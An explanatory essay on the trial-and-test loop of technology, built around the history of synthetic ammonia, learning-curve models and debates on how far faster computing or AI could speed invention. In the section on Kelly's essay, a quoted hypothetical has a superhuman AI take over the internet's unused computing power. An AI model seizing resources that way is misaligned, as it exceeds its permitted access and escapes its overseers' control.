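# How technology advances by trial, adjustment and testing, and what better computing would speed up

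## The stages of the loop, shown in the making of synthetic ammonia

New technology comes mostly from a repeated cycle. Someone has an idea, works out a design, gets materials and equipment, builds it, tests it in the physical world, and then changes the design based on the results. We call this cycle the trial loop, and one pass through it, in which someone builds and tests one design, a trial.

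Parts of the loop consist of thinking, and a computing system (any machine that calculates, predicts or reasons, from a simulation code to an advanced AI) can take over a growing share of that. If thinking took very little time and money, new technology would arrive sooner. How much sooner depends on how much of the loop is thinking and on how better thinking affects the rest of it.

| Stage | What happens | What it needs |
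|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone picks a goal and a way it might work | Thinking |
| Design | Someone settles the shapes, substances, temperatures and quantities. A simulation, which is a calculation of how the design would behave, belongs here | Thinking and calculation |
| Materials acquisition | People obtain the substances, parts, instruments and facilities that the trial needs | The physical world |
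| Building | People or machines make the object or substance | The physical world |
| Physical test | People put it to work and measure what happens | The physical world |
| Adjustment | Someone works out why the result came out as it did, and what to change | Mostly thinking, though a diagnosis often needs fresh measurements |

Faster computing helps directly with ideas, design and adjustment. The other stages take calendar time, no matter how fast anyone thinks.

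The development of synthetic ammonia, between about 1904 and 1913, illustrates the loop well. The chemists and engineers left detailed records, and nearly every stage was at some point the bottleneck, the stage that limits the speed of the whole loop.

### From a trace of ammonia to a working apparatus

Ammonia is a compound of nitrogen and hydrogen, and the starting point for most nitrogen fertiliser. Around 1900 farmers and explosives makers depended on nitrate from Chile and on a by-product of coking coal, and both supplies were limited. The idea of making ammonia directly from its two elements was already old. According to Johnson (2022), in *Making Ammonia*, chemists had worked at it for a century and had taken out several patents, none of them successful. In 1900 Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the founders of physical chemistry, thought he had done it. Carl Bosch, a young chemist at the German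 company BASF, repeated the experiment and found that the ammonia came from nitrogen that was already in Ostwald's iron catalyst. (A catalyst is a substance that speeds up a reaction without ending up in the product.)

What the idea lacked was a design, which here meant a temperature, a pressure and a catalyst. That was partly a matter for calculation. The reaction is

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

and it runs in both directions until it settles at an equilibrium, a fixed proportion of ammonia to the two gases. It gives off heat, so a low temperature favours ammonia. But in the cold the reaction is hopelessly slow, and in the heat the ammonia falls apart again. A catalyst gets the gases to equilibrium sooner and cannot shift it.

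Fritz Haber, a physical chemist in Karlsruhe, and his assistant Gabriel van Oordt measured the equilibrium. In 1905 they reported 0.012% ammonia at a little over 1,000 °C and normal pressure, which seemed too little for an industrial process. Still, the *Award ceremony speech* for Haber's later Nobel Prize called the demonstration of a true equilibrium the real basis of the synthesis. Once chemists know an equilibrium at one temperature and pressure, they can calculate it at others.

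The calculation pointed to pressure. Four volumes of gas turn into two, so squeezing the mixture pushes it towards ammonia. Take three parts hydrogen to one part nitrogen, and treat the gases as ideal. As long as ammonia makes up only a small share x of the gas, the equilibrium condition reduces to

x ≈ 0.32 × √K × P

where P is the pressure in atmospheres and K is the equilibrium constant, which depends only on temperature. Two hundred times the pressure therefore gives roughly two hundred times the ammonia: 0.012% becomes about 2.4% with no change of temperature. Cooling raises K, and Haber calculated that at 600 °C and 200 atmospheres the gas would hold around 8%. That is enough for a factory, provided the factory takes out the ammonia and sends the remaining gas round again.

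The calculation depended on measurement. Thermodynamics gave the shape of the curve that relates a reaction's energy to temperature, but not its height. Chemists normally fixed the height by measuring one equilibrium, as Haber had. In 1906 the Berlin chemist Walther Nernst published a theorem that let him calculate it from the heat properties of the pure substances, and his answer disagreed with Haber's. At a meeting in Hamburg in 1907, he called Haber's numbers very inaccurate and proposed that Haber measure again under pressure, where there would be more ammonia to measure. Haber did so with a new assistant, Robert Le Rossignol. Johnson finds that Haber's 1905 results were already highly accurate by modern values, and traces the disagreement to uncertain heat data rather than to anyone's equations. A faster calculation would have reached the same discrepancy sooner, because it would have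 used the same data.

The next stage was acquiring materials. High-pressure work needs expensive machines, and Haber wrote that he turned to industry mainly because state funds alone could not buy the apparatus he needed. In March 1908 he signed two contracts with BASF, one of them for ammonia. Building took until the middle of 1909. Le Rossignol and Haber made a small apparatus that circulated the gas continuously and used the heat of the outgoing gas to warm the incoming gas. They tried a range of metals in it as catalysts.

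The physical test took place in front of BASF staff on 2 July 1909. A bolt was faulty at the start, and the repair took so long that Bosch left before the ammonia began to drip. The BASF chemist Alwin Mittasch and the company's chief mechanic stayed. The apparatus made ammonia for several hours at about 175 atmospheres, using osmium and uranium catalysts.

### The search for a catalyst

Osmium is a rare metal that light bulb makers used at the time. Johnson puts the world supply at several dozen kilograms. Bosch (1932) put it at only a few kilograms in his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, and added that BASF had already bought it up. Either amount was far too little for an industry. Osmium also turns into a volatile oxide on contact with air, and uranium proved extremely sensitive to oxygen and water. So the design had passed its physical test but failed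 at materials acquisition. Reasoning could help chemists decide what to try instead, but it could not increase the supply of osmium.

Mittasch supplied that reasoning. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Mittasch, Alwin*, he hypothesized that the metal briefly forms a nitride, a compound with nitrogen, during the reaction. He knew from earlier work at BASF that nitrides form best in the presence of certain stable oxides. He therefore had reason to try metals mixed with oxides, whereas other chemists had mostly used the purest metals they could get. This idea and design work narrowed the search, but Mittasch still didn't know which mixture would work best.

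The rest was building and physical testing on a scale that Johnson calls inconceivable in a university. BASF's laboratory ran up to 20 high-pressure ovens at a time and could test 50 to 100 materials a week. Over a few years it tested more than 20,000 materials and mixtures. Bosch remembered 24 test converters running day and night for years. He gave 20,000 as the number of tests, not materials, and a promising mixture might be tested several times. Individual tests took a long time because a catalyst was useful only if it kept working.

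At the laboratory's top speed of 100 tests a week, the 20,000 tests would have taken nearly four years, and a full year would have covered only about 5,000. Yet Mittasch showed in January 1910, about half a year after the demonstration in Karlsruhe, that a mixed catalyst could match osmium. Most of the tests must therefore have come after this first success, to make the catalyst better, cheaper and more durable. This fits Bosch's account, which says the tests served both to discover the catalysts and to develop them to maximum efficiency.

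The most successful catalyst was porous iron with small additions of alumina and alkali. Haber remarked in a 1910 letter that he had tried pure iron hundreds of times, and that iron now worked when it was impure. In Johnson's view, the only way to find suitable catalysts was to make and test each possibility. Chemists were still working out what the additions do more than a century later. According to the Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025), the oxides form cement-like phases that hold the catalyst's porous structure together, and a highly dispersed form of potassium determines the reaction rate. Mittasch didn't know this, but he had a rough, useful guess to work from and 20 ovens for testing.

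### The steel that hydrogen destroyed

BASF worked on the catalyst, the gas supply and the reactor at the same time. The work on the gases shows that one stage of the loop can contain a whole loop. Pure hydrogen was a raw material, so getting it counts as materials acquisition. Bosch's team examined every known process for making it and found each one too expensive or its gas too impure, so they developed their own catalytic process, starting from coal and steam. That required a separate trial loop, including another search for a catalyst.

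Bosch began with the obvious reactor design, a steel tube with walls about 30 mm thick, filled with catalyst and heated from outside. His team built two and ran them in a reinforced concrete chamber, well away from people. Both burst after 80 hours.

Adjustment began with finding out why the tubes had broken. Bosch first suspected nitrogen, because the chemical literature described a brittle compound of iron and nitrogen, while hydrogen seemed harmless. But chemical analysis showed no nitrogen in the damaged steel. Bosch, who had started out as a metallurgist, then examined the structure of the metal under a microscope, a method that chemical engineers of the time hardly knew. Carbon steel gets its strength from carbon-bearing crystals scattered through the iron, and these had vanished from the inside of the tubes. Hydrogen had seeped into the hot wall and reacted with the carbon to form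 methane, and the trapped methane had cracked the metal from within. Most of this diagnosis was reasoning, but it also needed two rounds of laboratory work on the tubes, which could start only after they had broken.

Carefully controlling the temperature only delayed the damage. The team tested every metal that might protect the steel, but hydrogen either destroyed each one or passed through it. An early design had relied on copper for the heat-exchanger tubes, but within weeks copper proved worse than iron.

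Bosch then stopped looking for a wall that hydrogen could not damage. He reasoned that a reactor wall does two jobs, withstanding the pressure and keeping the gas in, and he gave each job to a different part. A thin lining of soft steel kept the gas in, and a thick outer jacket bore the pressure. The little hydrogen that seeped through the lining escaped through grooves and small holes in the jacket before it could build up pressure and attack the strong steel. The lining went brittle, but this did not matter because the jacket held it in place. BASF's patent dates from February 1911 and the first converter of this kind from March. This step looks more like pure thought than any other in the story, and Bosch said that the whole development depended on it to a greater or lesser extent.

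The new converters ran for longer, which exposed another problem. With the heat coming from outside, the jackets slowly buckled and cracked, and there was a series of heavy explosions. The next design produced heat inside the reactor by burning a little of the hydrogen. The compressors then available were built for air and could run for no more than half a day without stopping. It took years of work to build ones that could run for six months. The first plant, at Oppau, started up on 9 September 1913, according to BASF's *Who we are*. That was five and a half years after Haber's contract and a little over four years after the demonstration. Bosch's account of those years is mostly about things his team built, ran and broke.

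### Variation, selection and informed guesses

Many writers have noticed that this way of working resembles biological evolution. Variants appear, the environment removes most of them, and the survivors start the next round. The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the idea its best-known general form, in which all growth of knowledge depends on blind variation and selective retention. The aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti applied it to his own field in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990).

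The word "blind" can mislead, because nothing about Mittasch's search was random. *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress* (Spescha, 2026) sensibly follows Campbell in calling a trial blind when nobody can foresee its outcome. If people could foresee it, they would not need the trial. Engineers can still use what they already know to narrow down what to try, often by a great deal. Mittasch knew that oxides help nitrides to form, but he did not know that alumina and alkali in iron would beat the alternatives.

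Vincenti's history of flight, as Spescha relates it, shows trial and error becoming better informed over time. French builders at the start of the twentieth century made various types of flying machine and took them up to see whether they flew, with little systematic research behind them. Later engineers knew enough to test a candidate design with mathematical analysis and wind tunnels first, so they could do much of the selection earlier and more cheaply. They still needed many rounds, each using the results of the last, before they could release a design for production.

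Engineers have another advantage over evolution, and also over scientists, because they can choose which problem to solve. K. Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology, *Engines Of Creation*, illustrates this with proteins, the chain molecules that fold into the working parts of cells. Predicting how a natural protein folds is a scientific problem, and natural proteins did not evolve to be easy to predict, whereas designing a protein that folds predictably is an engineering problem, in which the designer can use only the kinds of chain that people understand. Bosch similarly could not prevent the hydrogen attack, so he chose a lining that made preventing it unnecessary.

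Selection works well in technology partly because the test results are clear. Spescha compares a prototype with a statistical study. A regression on the wrong model still produces a tidy number, but a prototype puts its designer's assumptions into physical form. If the designer wrongly assumes that a steel is strong enough, the tube bursts. Experts can also dispute for years whether something is possible, but a working machine settles the question, and the whole field can then work on improving one design.

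This is broadly right, and the ammonia story supports it, with some reservations. Bosch's tubes burst within 80 hours, which showed him that his design had failed but not why, and his first explanation was wrong. Ostwald's apparatus of 1900 did produce ammonia, so it seemed to work until Bosch found out where the nitrogen came from. A clear result can also take a long time to get, because the only way to learn that a catalyst would last for months was to run it for months.

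### Amdahl's law

How much would infinitely fast thinking save in a project like this? The usual first answer comes from Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for machines that speed up only part of a program. Take the total time of a project as 1, and let p be the share that goes to thinking. If thinking becomes s times faster, its share shrinks to p/s while the remaining 1 − p stays as it was, so the whole project becomes

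1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose thinking takes 40% of the time. Then thinking ten times faster makes the project 1.56 times faster, and infinitely fast thinking makes it 1/0.6, or 1.67, times faster. There the formula stops. To get a tenfold speed-up from thinking alone, thinking would have to fill at least 90% of the project. (Economists have a more general version of this reasoning, for whole economies.)

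The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a real project only if the stages are separate and the number of trials stays the same, and neither condition is sure to hold.

A project of ten trials, each with four weeks of thinking followed by six weeks of obtaining, building and testing, takes 100 weeks. Infinitely fast thinking would cut that to 60. If the designers instead work on the next candidate while the current one is in the test rig, as people do when they can, the project takes 64 weeks. Infinitely fast thinking would then save only the first four weeks, a speed-up by a factor of 1.07. The drawback of overlapping the work is that the designers don't have the latest result. BASF's chemists had two dozen converters running day and night, and had plenty of time to think while they waited.

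The speedup can also be larger than Amdahl's formula predicts when stages affect one another. The catalyst determined the reactor's temperature, pressure and size. BASF's best early catalysts needed at least 400 to 450 °C, and at that temperature hydrogen ruined ordinary steel within hours or days. A better idea about the catalyst could have saved months of work on the steel. The formula misses such savings because it treats the time for physical work as fixed.

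The number of trials matters even more. If better thinking took no time and let the same imaginary project succeed in five trials instead of ten, the project would finish in 30 weeks, a speed-up of 3.3 rather than the 1.67 given by the formula. But if designers can produce plausible candidates effortlessly, they may test more of them. Fifteen trials would take 90 weeks, only 10 fewer than the original 100, though the product might be better. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on the quality of the guesses. Mittasch's guess about oxides probably saved BASF many tests of pure metals, while Bosch's guess about nitrogen saved him no tests, although it was reasonable given what he had read.

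## How improvement depends on the number and choice of trials

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build. Each time the total number built doubled, the cost of the next one fell by about the same percentage. Researchers have since found similar patterns in many other products. They plot them as performance curves, which relate a technology's cost or quality to the number of trials or units made so far. As a formula, Wright's law is

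c = a × y^(−α)

where c is the cost of a unit, y is the number made so far, a is the cost of the first one, and α is a number that fixes how fast the cost falls. A typical α is about 0.32, which makes the 200th unit cost 80% as much as the 100th.

Wright's law describes how costs fall as cumulative production grows, but it doesn't explain why. People who make more of something also get more chances to change it, and in a few simple models, trial and error alone can produce a cost curve of the same shape. These models also give a rough estimate of how much improvement extra trials bring.

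### One part and random draws

The simplest model comes from the economist John Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986). In each trial, a manufacturer draws one method at random from a fixed population of possible methods and adopts it if it is cheaper than the current one.

Suppose the costs lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and the maker starts at 1. After t trials the expected cost is

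c(t) = 1 / (1 + t)

This is because the t costs are like points scattered along a line from 0 to 1, cutting it into t + 1 pieces. By symmetry, each piece has the same average length, 1/(t + 1), and the lowest cost is the length of the first piece. After 9 trials the lowest cost averages a tenth, and after 99 trials a hundredth.

Most of those trials fail. The best of t draws is equally likely to have come at any point in the sequence, so the chance that the latest trial is the best so far is 1/t. A thousand trials therefore contain, on average, only 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000 improvements, or about 7.5. Each improvement halves the cost on average, which also halves the chance that the next trial will succeed. As the cost falls, the next improvement takes proportionally more trials, and this produces the power law.

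Cheap methods may be rarer than uniform draws imply. Suppose the chance of drawing a cost below c is c^γ, where a larger γ (gamma) means that improvements are harder to find. When γ = 1, the draws are uniform, as above. When γ = 3, halving the cost makes the next improvement eight times rarer, and the cost falls roughly as t^(−1/3) instead of 1/t.

### Parts that affect one another

Real technologies have many parts, and a change to one often upsets others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built this into the model. A part in their sense can also be a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. Changing one part alters the costs of d parts, namely itself and d − 1 others. A trial has four steps:

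1. Pick a part at random.
2. Look up which parts depend on it.
3. Draw new costs at random for all of these parts.
4. Add up the new costs. If the sum is lower than before, keep all the changes, and otherwise reject them all.

The all-or-nothing rule in the last step makes linked parts hard to improve. Suppose every part currently costs 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and new costs are drawn uniformly from that scale. A part that stands alone improves in 1 trial out of 10. Three linked parts cost 0.3 together, and the chance that three new draws add up to less than that is 0.3³/6, or about 1 in 222. Once the costs have halved, the lone part improves in 1 trial out of 20 and the three linked parts in about 1 out of 1,778.

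So halving the cost makes the next success 2^d times rarer, or 2^(γd) times for any difficulty γ. Each success still removes a similar fraction of the cost. Putting the two together gives the average change per trial,

dc/dt ≈ −K × c^(γd + 1)

where K is a constant. The solution of this equation, after enough trials, is a cost that falls as t^(−1/(γd)). The total number of parts affects how long the curve takes to get going, but it has no effect on the exponent.

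In most designs, some parts are more interconnected than others. McNerney and colleagues therefore find, for each part, the change that alters it while disturbing the fewest parts in total. This change may be to the part itself or to another part that affects it. The number of parts disturbed is that part's score, and the highest score in the design is the design complexity, d*. The long-run exponent is then 1/(γd*).

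The part that improves most slowly eventually determines how fast the total cost falls, because the other parts become too cheap to matter. Suppose a product has two parts that each cost 50 at first, and that after t trials the cost of the first has fallen as t^(−1/2) and the cost of the second as t^(−1/4). When the number of trials has grown ten-thousandfold, the first part costs 0.5 and the second costs 5. The second now makes up 91% of the total, so further work on the first can hardly reduce it. When one part dominates like this, the simulated total cost stays flat for long stretches and then drops sharply, because it depends on rare lucky draws for that part.

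The exponent makes an enormous difference to what trials can achieve:

| γd* | Cost after twice as many trials | Trials needed to halve the cost | Trials needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 71% | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 6 | 89% | 64 times as many | 1,000,000 times as many |

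The row for γd* = 3 matches the fall of about 20% per doubling that is common in real data. On such a curve, a tenfold saving takes a thousand times as many trials.

Some evidence suggests that entanglement slows the improvement of real technologies. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, compared 27 fields of technology whose performance improved by 3 to 65% a year. In the 100 most-cited patents of each field, they counted six words that tend to signal trouble between parts, among them "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Aircraft patents had the most. Fields with fewer of these words tended to improve faster, as the model predicts. The rate of improvement had a correlation of 0.56 with the inverse of the word count, which accounts for about 31% of the variation, though counting words is a crude way to measure how entangled a design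 is.

Engineers can also change how entangled a design is, which the model leaves out. Bosch did this when he split the reactor wall into a lining and a jacket, whose materials he could choose almost separately. In the model's terms, he lowered d. If γd* falls from 3 to 2, the next tenfold saving takes a hundred times as many trials instead of a thousand times as many, and no realistic increase in the number of test rigs could match that. Koen Frenken, an economist of innovation, similarly told MIT News that research budgets should go partly towards simplifying existing technologies, so that people learn faster how to improve them.

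### The best of many draws

Costs cannot fall below zero, but crop yields have no such obvious limit. After studying how plant breeders had improved sugarcane, Evenson and Kislev (1976) worked out what repeated trials achieve in that case in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*. In their model, a researcher tests n varieties and keeps the best. They illustrate it with an exponential distribution, in which most results are near the minimum and higher ones are steadily rarer.

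The average result can be built up one draw at a time. The nth draw has a chance of 1/n of being the best so far. When a draw from an exponential distribution does beat the record, it beats it by the same amount on average however high the record already is. Call that amount one unit. The nth draw therefore adds 1/n of a unit on average, and the expected best of n draws is

θ + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

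where θ (theta) is the bottom of the distribution. The best of 10 draws lies about 2.9 units above the bottom, the best of 100 about 5.2, the best of 1,000 about 7.5 and the best of 10,000 about 9.8. Each tenfold rise in the number of draws adds roughly 2.3 units, which is the natural logarithm of 10.

At some point another trial costs more than it is likely to bring in, and a sensible researcher stops. Evenson and Kislev call a technology exhausted at that point, and they stress that this is an economic condition. If trials become cheaper, the search starts again. A larger market has a similar effect, since a small gain in yield is worth more when it applies to more fields.

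### What more ideas and more blind trials can buy

In all these models, an untested idea adds nothing, because the variable t counts only completed trials. Extra ideas help only if the builders were short of things to try, or if someone can tell which ideas are better than the rest.

The number of possible ideas rarely limits improvement. Jones (2022) showed that even when very good results are as rare as they are in an exponential distribution, the economy can keep growing exponentially if the number of draws grows as fast as the number of possible combinations. The number of combinations grows very fast. With 60 ingredients, each either in or out, there are more than a billion billion recipes. But a recipe counts as a draw only when someone finds out how good it is. At the 100 tests a week that BASF's laboratory managed at its peak, testing every recipe would take over 200 trillion years.

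More blind trials improve the result, especially at the start. If BASF had drawn its 20,000 tests blindly from an exponential distribution, which it did not, the first 100 would have gained it 5.2 units and the other 19,900 only 5.3 more. Those last 5.3 units might still have been worth the money to a company about to build factories.

These diminishing returns limit how much extra trials can improve a product in a given time, but faster trials still bring each improvement forward. With γd* = 3, a laboratory that runs ten times as many trials in a year ends the year with a cost only 54% lower than it otherwise would have. It also reaches any given cost in a tenth of the time, because it moves along the same curve ten times faster.

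### How knowledge reduces the number of trials

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 candidates works. Testing them one at a time in random order takes about 512 tests on average. If each test can instead show which half of the remaining candidates contains the right one, ten tests are enough, because 2^10 = 1,024. With a million candidates, this method takes 20 tests instead of about half a million.

Halving the candidates with each test works only when they are connected, so that one result can rule out many of them. An electrician looking for a break in a cable with 1,024 sections can start by testing at the middle, because a current that gets that far must have passed through every section before it. Someone trying codes on a combination lock can't do this, because a wrong code rules out only itself. The ammonia project had problems of both kinds. Chemical analysis showed no nitrogen in Bosch's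 burst tubes, and that one result ruled out every explanation that depended on nitrogen being there. Mittasch's search for a catalyst was more like trying codes on the lock, although he used a guess about oxides to choose which catalysts to try first.

Ten is also the minimum for yes-or-no tests. Someone with no reason to favour any of the 1,024 candidates cannot reliably find the right one in fewer, however clever they are. Fewer tests can be enough if the searcher knows beforehand that some candidates are likelier than others, or if each test gives more information. For example, if each measurement has 32 distinguishable outcomes and divides the remaining candidates equally among them, two measurements are enough. Much of the argument over whether a superior reasoner would need few tests is about how much prior knowledge and more informative tests can reduce the number.

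Partial knowledge also reduces the number of tests needed. A theory that correctly rules out 90% of the candidates leaves about 102, and testing those one at a time takes about 51 tests on average. If the theory wrongly rules out the one that works, all 102 tests fail and the search has to start again. Ranking candidates with an imperfect predictor is less risky, because an error can move the working candidate down the list but doesn't remove it.

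Sugarcane breeding shows the size of the gain in practice. Breeders at a research station in Barbados at first raised seedlings from random crosses and kept the best. This gave them ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 the station began a second programme, in which breeders chose parent plants for the traits they wanted. Evenson and Kislev compare the two programmes from 1929 to 1939. The old one needed about 13,000 seedlings for each successful variety, while the new one needed 1,800 for each of its first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine.

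Choosing the parents thus cut the number of trials per success by a factor of roughly five to seven. The breeders still had to grow thousands of plants, and even within the new programme each success soon began to take more trials. In the model, applied research draws from a distribution, while basic research moves the distribution, for instance by raising θ. If both continue at a constant rate, the technology in use eventually improves as fast as basic knowledge does. More testing then keeps practice closer to what the knowledge allows, but it does not raise the long-run rate of improvement.

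Nelson (1982), in *The Role of Knowledge in R&D Efficiency*, took up the same question more generally. Economists could explain fairly well why firms wanted to invent, but they had trouble explaining why firms were able to. Everyone agreed that invention goes faster where technological knowledge is strong, and Nelson wanted to give "the strength of knowledge" a concrete meaning. He modeled how knowledge makes research and development more efficient, rather than treating it as a stock of capital, as was usual. The halving example and the sugarcane figures suggest one concrete measure, which is how many trials a piece of knowledge saves.

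### When science helps inventors

Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, treat invention as a search for useful combinations of components. They suggest that science can help inventors find good combinations more directly and avoid hopeless ones, and can give them a reason to continue after failures. They tested this idea with patents.

*Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, illustrates all three. Several large companies had spent millions on inkjet printing without getting a reliable product, because the ink, the heating elements and the electrical signal all affected one another. Hewlett-Packard succeeded after its researchers studied the physics of bubbles in superheated liquids. The Lord Corporation, which made dampers, was struggling with fluids that thicken in an electric field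 when one of its engineers calculated that even the best of them would be impractical. The company switched to fluids that respond to magnetism, but still had to experiment to find a good one. At Eli Lilly, David Wong kept working on a group of compounds that had already given disappointing results, because he had a theory about how brain cells take up serotonin, and he eventually found Prozac.

These are success stories, so they cannot show how often a theory misleads people. The patent data are a better test. Fleming and Sorenson studied the 16,822 US patents granted in May and June 1990 that had at least one reference. Only 2,919 cited scientific publications. They measured each patent's usefulness by counting how often later patents cited it. To estimate how strongly an invention's components depended on one another, they looked at how readily earlier inventors had combined the same patent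 subclasses with others.

Inventions that cited science tended to receive more later citations. The advantage was greatest when their components were highly interdependent, and science offered little help when the components were largely independent. This fits the models well. Blind trials make quick progress on independent components, so guidance can save few trials, but they succeed so rarely on interdependent ones that even a rough guide is useful.

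The average effect was modest. *Science Quality and the Value of Inventions* (Poege, Harhoff and colleagues, 2019) reports it as an elasticity of about 10%, so 1% more references to science went with about 0.1% more later citations. Those citations don't prove that science improved the search. In a companion paper, Sorenson and Fleming argued that patents based on published science get more citations because publication spreads the knowledge to more people. Patent citations are also a noisy measure because attorneys and examiners add many of them, as *Prediction of Emerging Technologies Based on Analysis of the U.S. Patent Citation Network* (2012) points out.

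Poege and colleagues studied a far larger sample of 4.8 million patent families (a family is the set of patents that protect one invention in different countries). Families that drew on the most-cited tenth of the science received about 10.1 citations from US patents within five years, compared with 5.1 for families that cited no science and 4.9 for those that drew on the least-cited tenth. If the difference reflects better searching, then only good science improves the search. But the data are correlations, and strong companies may be better at both reading science and inventing.

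### How well the curves fit, and what they leave out

Wright's law fits real costs well enough for planners to rely on it. The *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses it to estimate how the cost of magnets and lasers would fall as manufacturers made more of them, and treats the rate of learning as a source of uncertainty. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, checked such forecasts against records of 51 products and technologies. They forecast a range of possible costs and found that the method worked reasonably well.

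Other curves fit about as well, however. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that the costs of many technologies fall exponentially with time, each at its own rate, as in a generalised Moore's law. The two patterns are hard to tell apart. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) credits Devendra Sahal with noticing that if production grows exponentially while cost falls exponentially, a plot of cost against production automatically follows Wright's law. For example, if production doubles every two years and cost falls by 20% in the same two years, the curve looks the same whether the extra production caused the saving or both followed from something else. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that more trials would have lowered the cost faster.

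The number of trials is hard to observe. Researchers usually substitute the number of units made, although a factory can make a million identical units without trying anything new. They also use investment, research spending or time, and McNerney and colleagues note that researchers seriously dispute which measure is best. Their model draws each new version without regard to earlier ones, and they say an intelligent designer should be able to do better.

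The power law also lets cost fall towards zero for ever, although real products contain materials that cost something. If 30% of a product's initial cost is raw material that cannot get cheaper, and the rest follows the curve with γd* = 3, a thousandfold rise in trials cuts the cost to 37% of its starting level instead of 10%. Muth's theory, however, allows cost reduction to eventually end, since the maker is searching a fixed population of methods.

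The models leave out time, which is their most serious omission for anyone interested in speed. They count trials without regard to how long each one takes or how many run at once. Suppose each test takes a month. Narrowing the 1,024 candidates to one by repeated halving takes ten months, because each of the ten tests depends on the result of the one before. A laboratory with no theory could have the answer in one month by testing every candidate at once, if it could get 1,024 test rigs and the materials to fill them.

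## The view that the physical world sets the pace

Designing a month-long test faster does not shorten the test. Some writers conclude that even a vastly better computing system would speed up technology much less than its admirers expect, because most of the delay occurs outside the computer.

### Kelly's essay on "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly put this bluntly in 2008 in *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium. He predicted that "not much" would happen the day after an AI smarter than people appeared. He was attacking a scenario in which such an AI solves one technical problem after another within days. In the version he quotes, the AI takes over the internet's unused computing power, works out in a few hours how artificial proteins fold, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny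 device, which can build more advanced ones.

He calls the mistake thinkism, the belief that intelligent thought alone can solve a problem. He argues that nobody can find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because too much of the necessary data is missing. He also says an AI couldn't study every past experiment on nuclear fission and have a working fusion reactor within a day. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and no amount of intelligence speeds up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles.

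The scenario does contain some physical work, since laboratories make the proteins and a courier brings them. What it leaves out is failure. The proteins work the first time, so an entire technology takes one trial, whereas BASF ran about 20,000 tests for its catalyst. Kelly and his opponents therefore disagree mostly about how many trials a very good thinker would need. (Computers have since become very good at predicting protein structures, but that was only one step of the scenario.)

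### Four claims with different consequences

Kelly's essay runs together four claims, and each implies something different about speed.

**Some of the data do not exist yet.** Without new data, more thinking eventually returns to the same ideas. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) cites an experiment in which Pal and colleagues let an AI system extend a network of scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, the new concepts no longer took the network further from its starting point, though the system kept finding new links between them. The experiment tested only one system, but the general point is hard to dispute. However, needing new data does not necessarily mean a long delay, because a missing measurement may take ten minutes. Bosch's team had to examine a piece of burst tube under a microscope to see that the steel had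 lost its carbon.

**The process under test is slow.** Each test therefore takes a minimum time that extra equipment can't reduce. This matters most when a laboratory has to run its tests in sequence. Better thinking can reduce the number of tests, but each remaining test still takes its full time.

**The apparatus is missing.** A collider takes years to build, but most of the delay comes at the start, and physicists can then use the machine to answer many questions. The building time depends on money, suppliers and the design, and is not fixed by a law of nature. Better thinking can improve at least the design. Physicists without a collider could still find things in the data from earlier machines, so Kelly overstates the case when he writes that they would learn nothing new.

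**People have to check a model against the world.** Kelly accepts that a computer could simulate a cell much faster than the cell lives, but adds that researchers would have to test the simulation at the cell's own pace. That is true the first time, but once they have checked a model, they can use it on thousands of designs, provided these resemble the cases they checked it on. Even five years of checking would add little time per design if the model were used on ten thousand of them.

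Skipping real-world testing can do harm. *AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) describes a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Hospital use exposed the error, but a sharp analyst could have found it by reading the list of inputs. Some failures that seem to come from too little real-world testing therefore also come from poor reasoning.

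### Limits that people set

Computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan add a limit that Kelly barely mentions, which is how much experimenting people will put up with. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself. Both improved through a similar loop, in which better software produced better data, which in turn improved the software. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while the cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving from one round to the next.

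Suppose, for illustration, that a developer drives 1,000 miles in the first year and needs to reach a billion miles a year, a millionfold increase. This takes 20 years if it is safe only to double the distance each year, but six if it is safe to multiply it by ten. Better software might justify the larger increase, but the public will first want to see the cars drive well, which also requires more driving.

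The same authors expect similar trouble in ordinary businesses. Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, so an AI can't learn it by reading and may have to learn it separately in each firm. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan wrote that learning from the internet was over and that AI now had to learn by doing. For drugs and economic policies, that means experimenting on people. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that no AI, however capable, can fully take over a medical researcher's work unless society lets it run large medical experiments on people. They think society should not and will not allow this.

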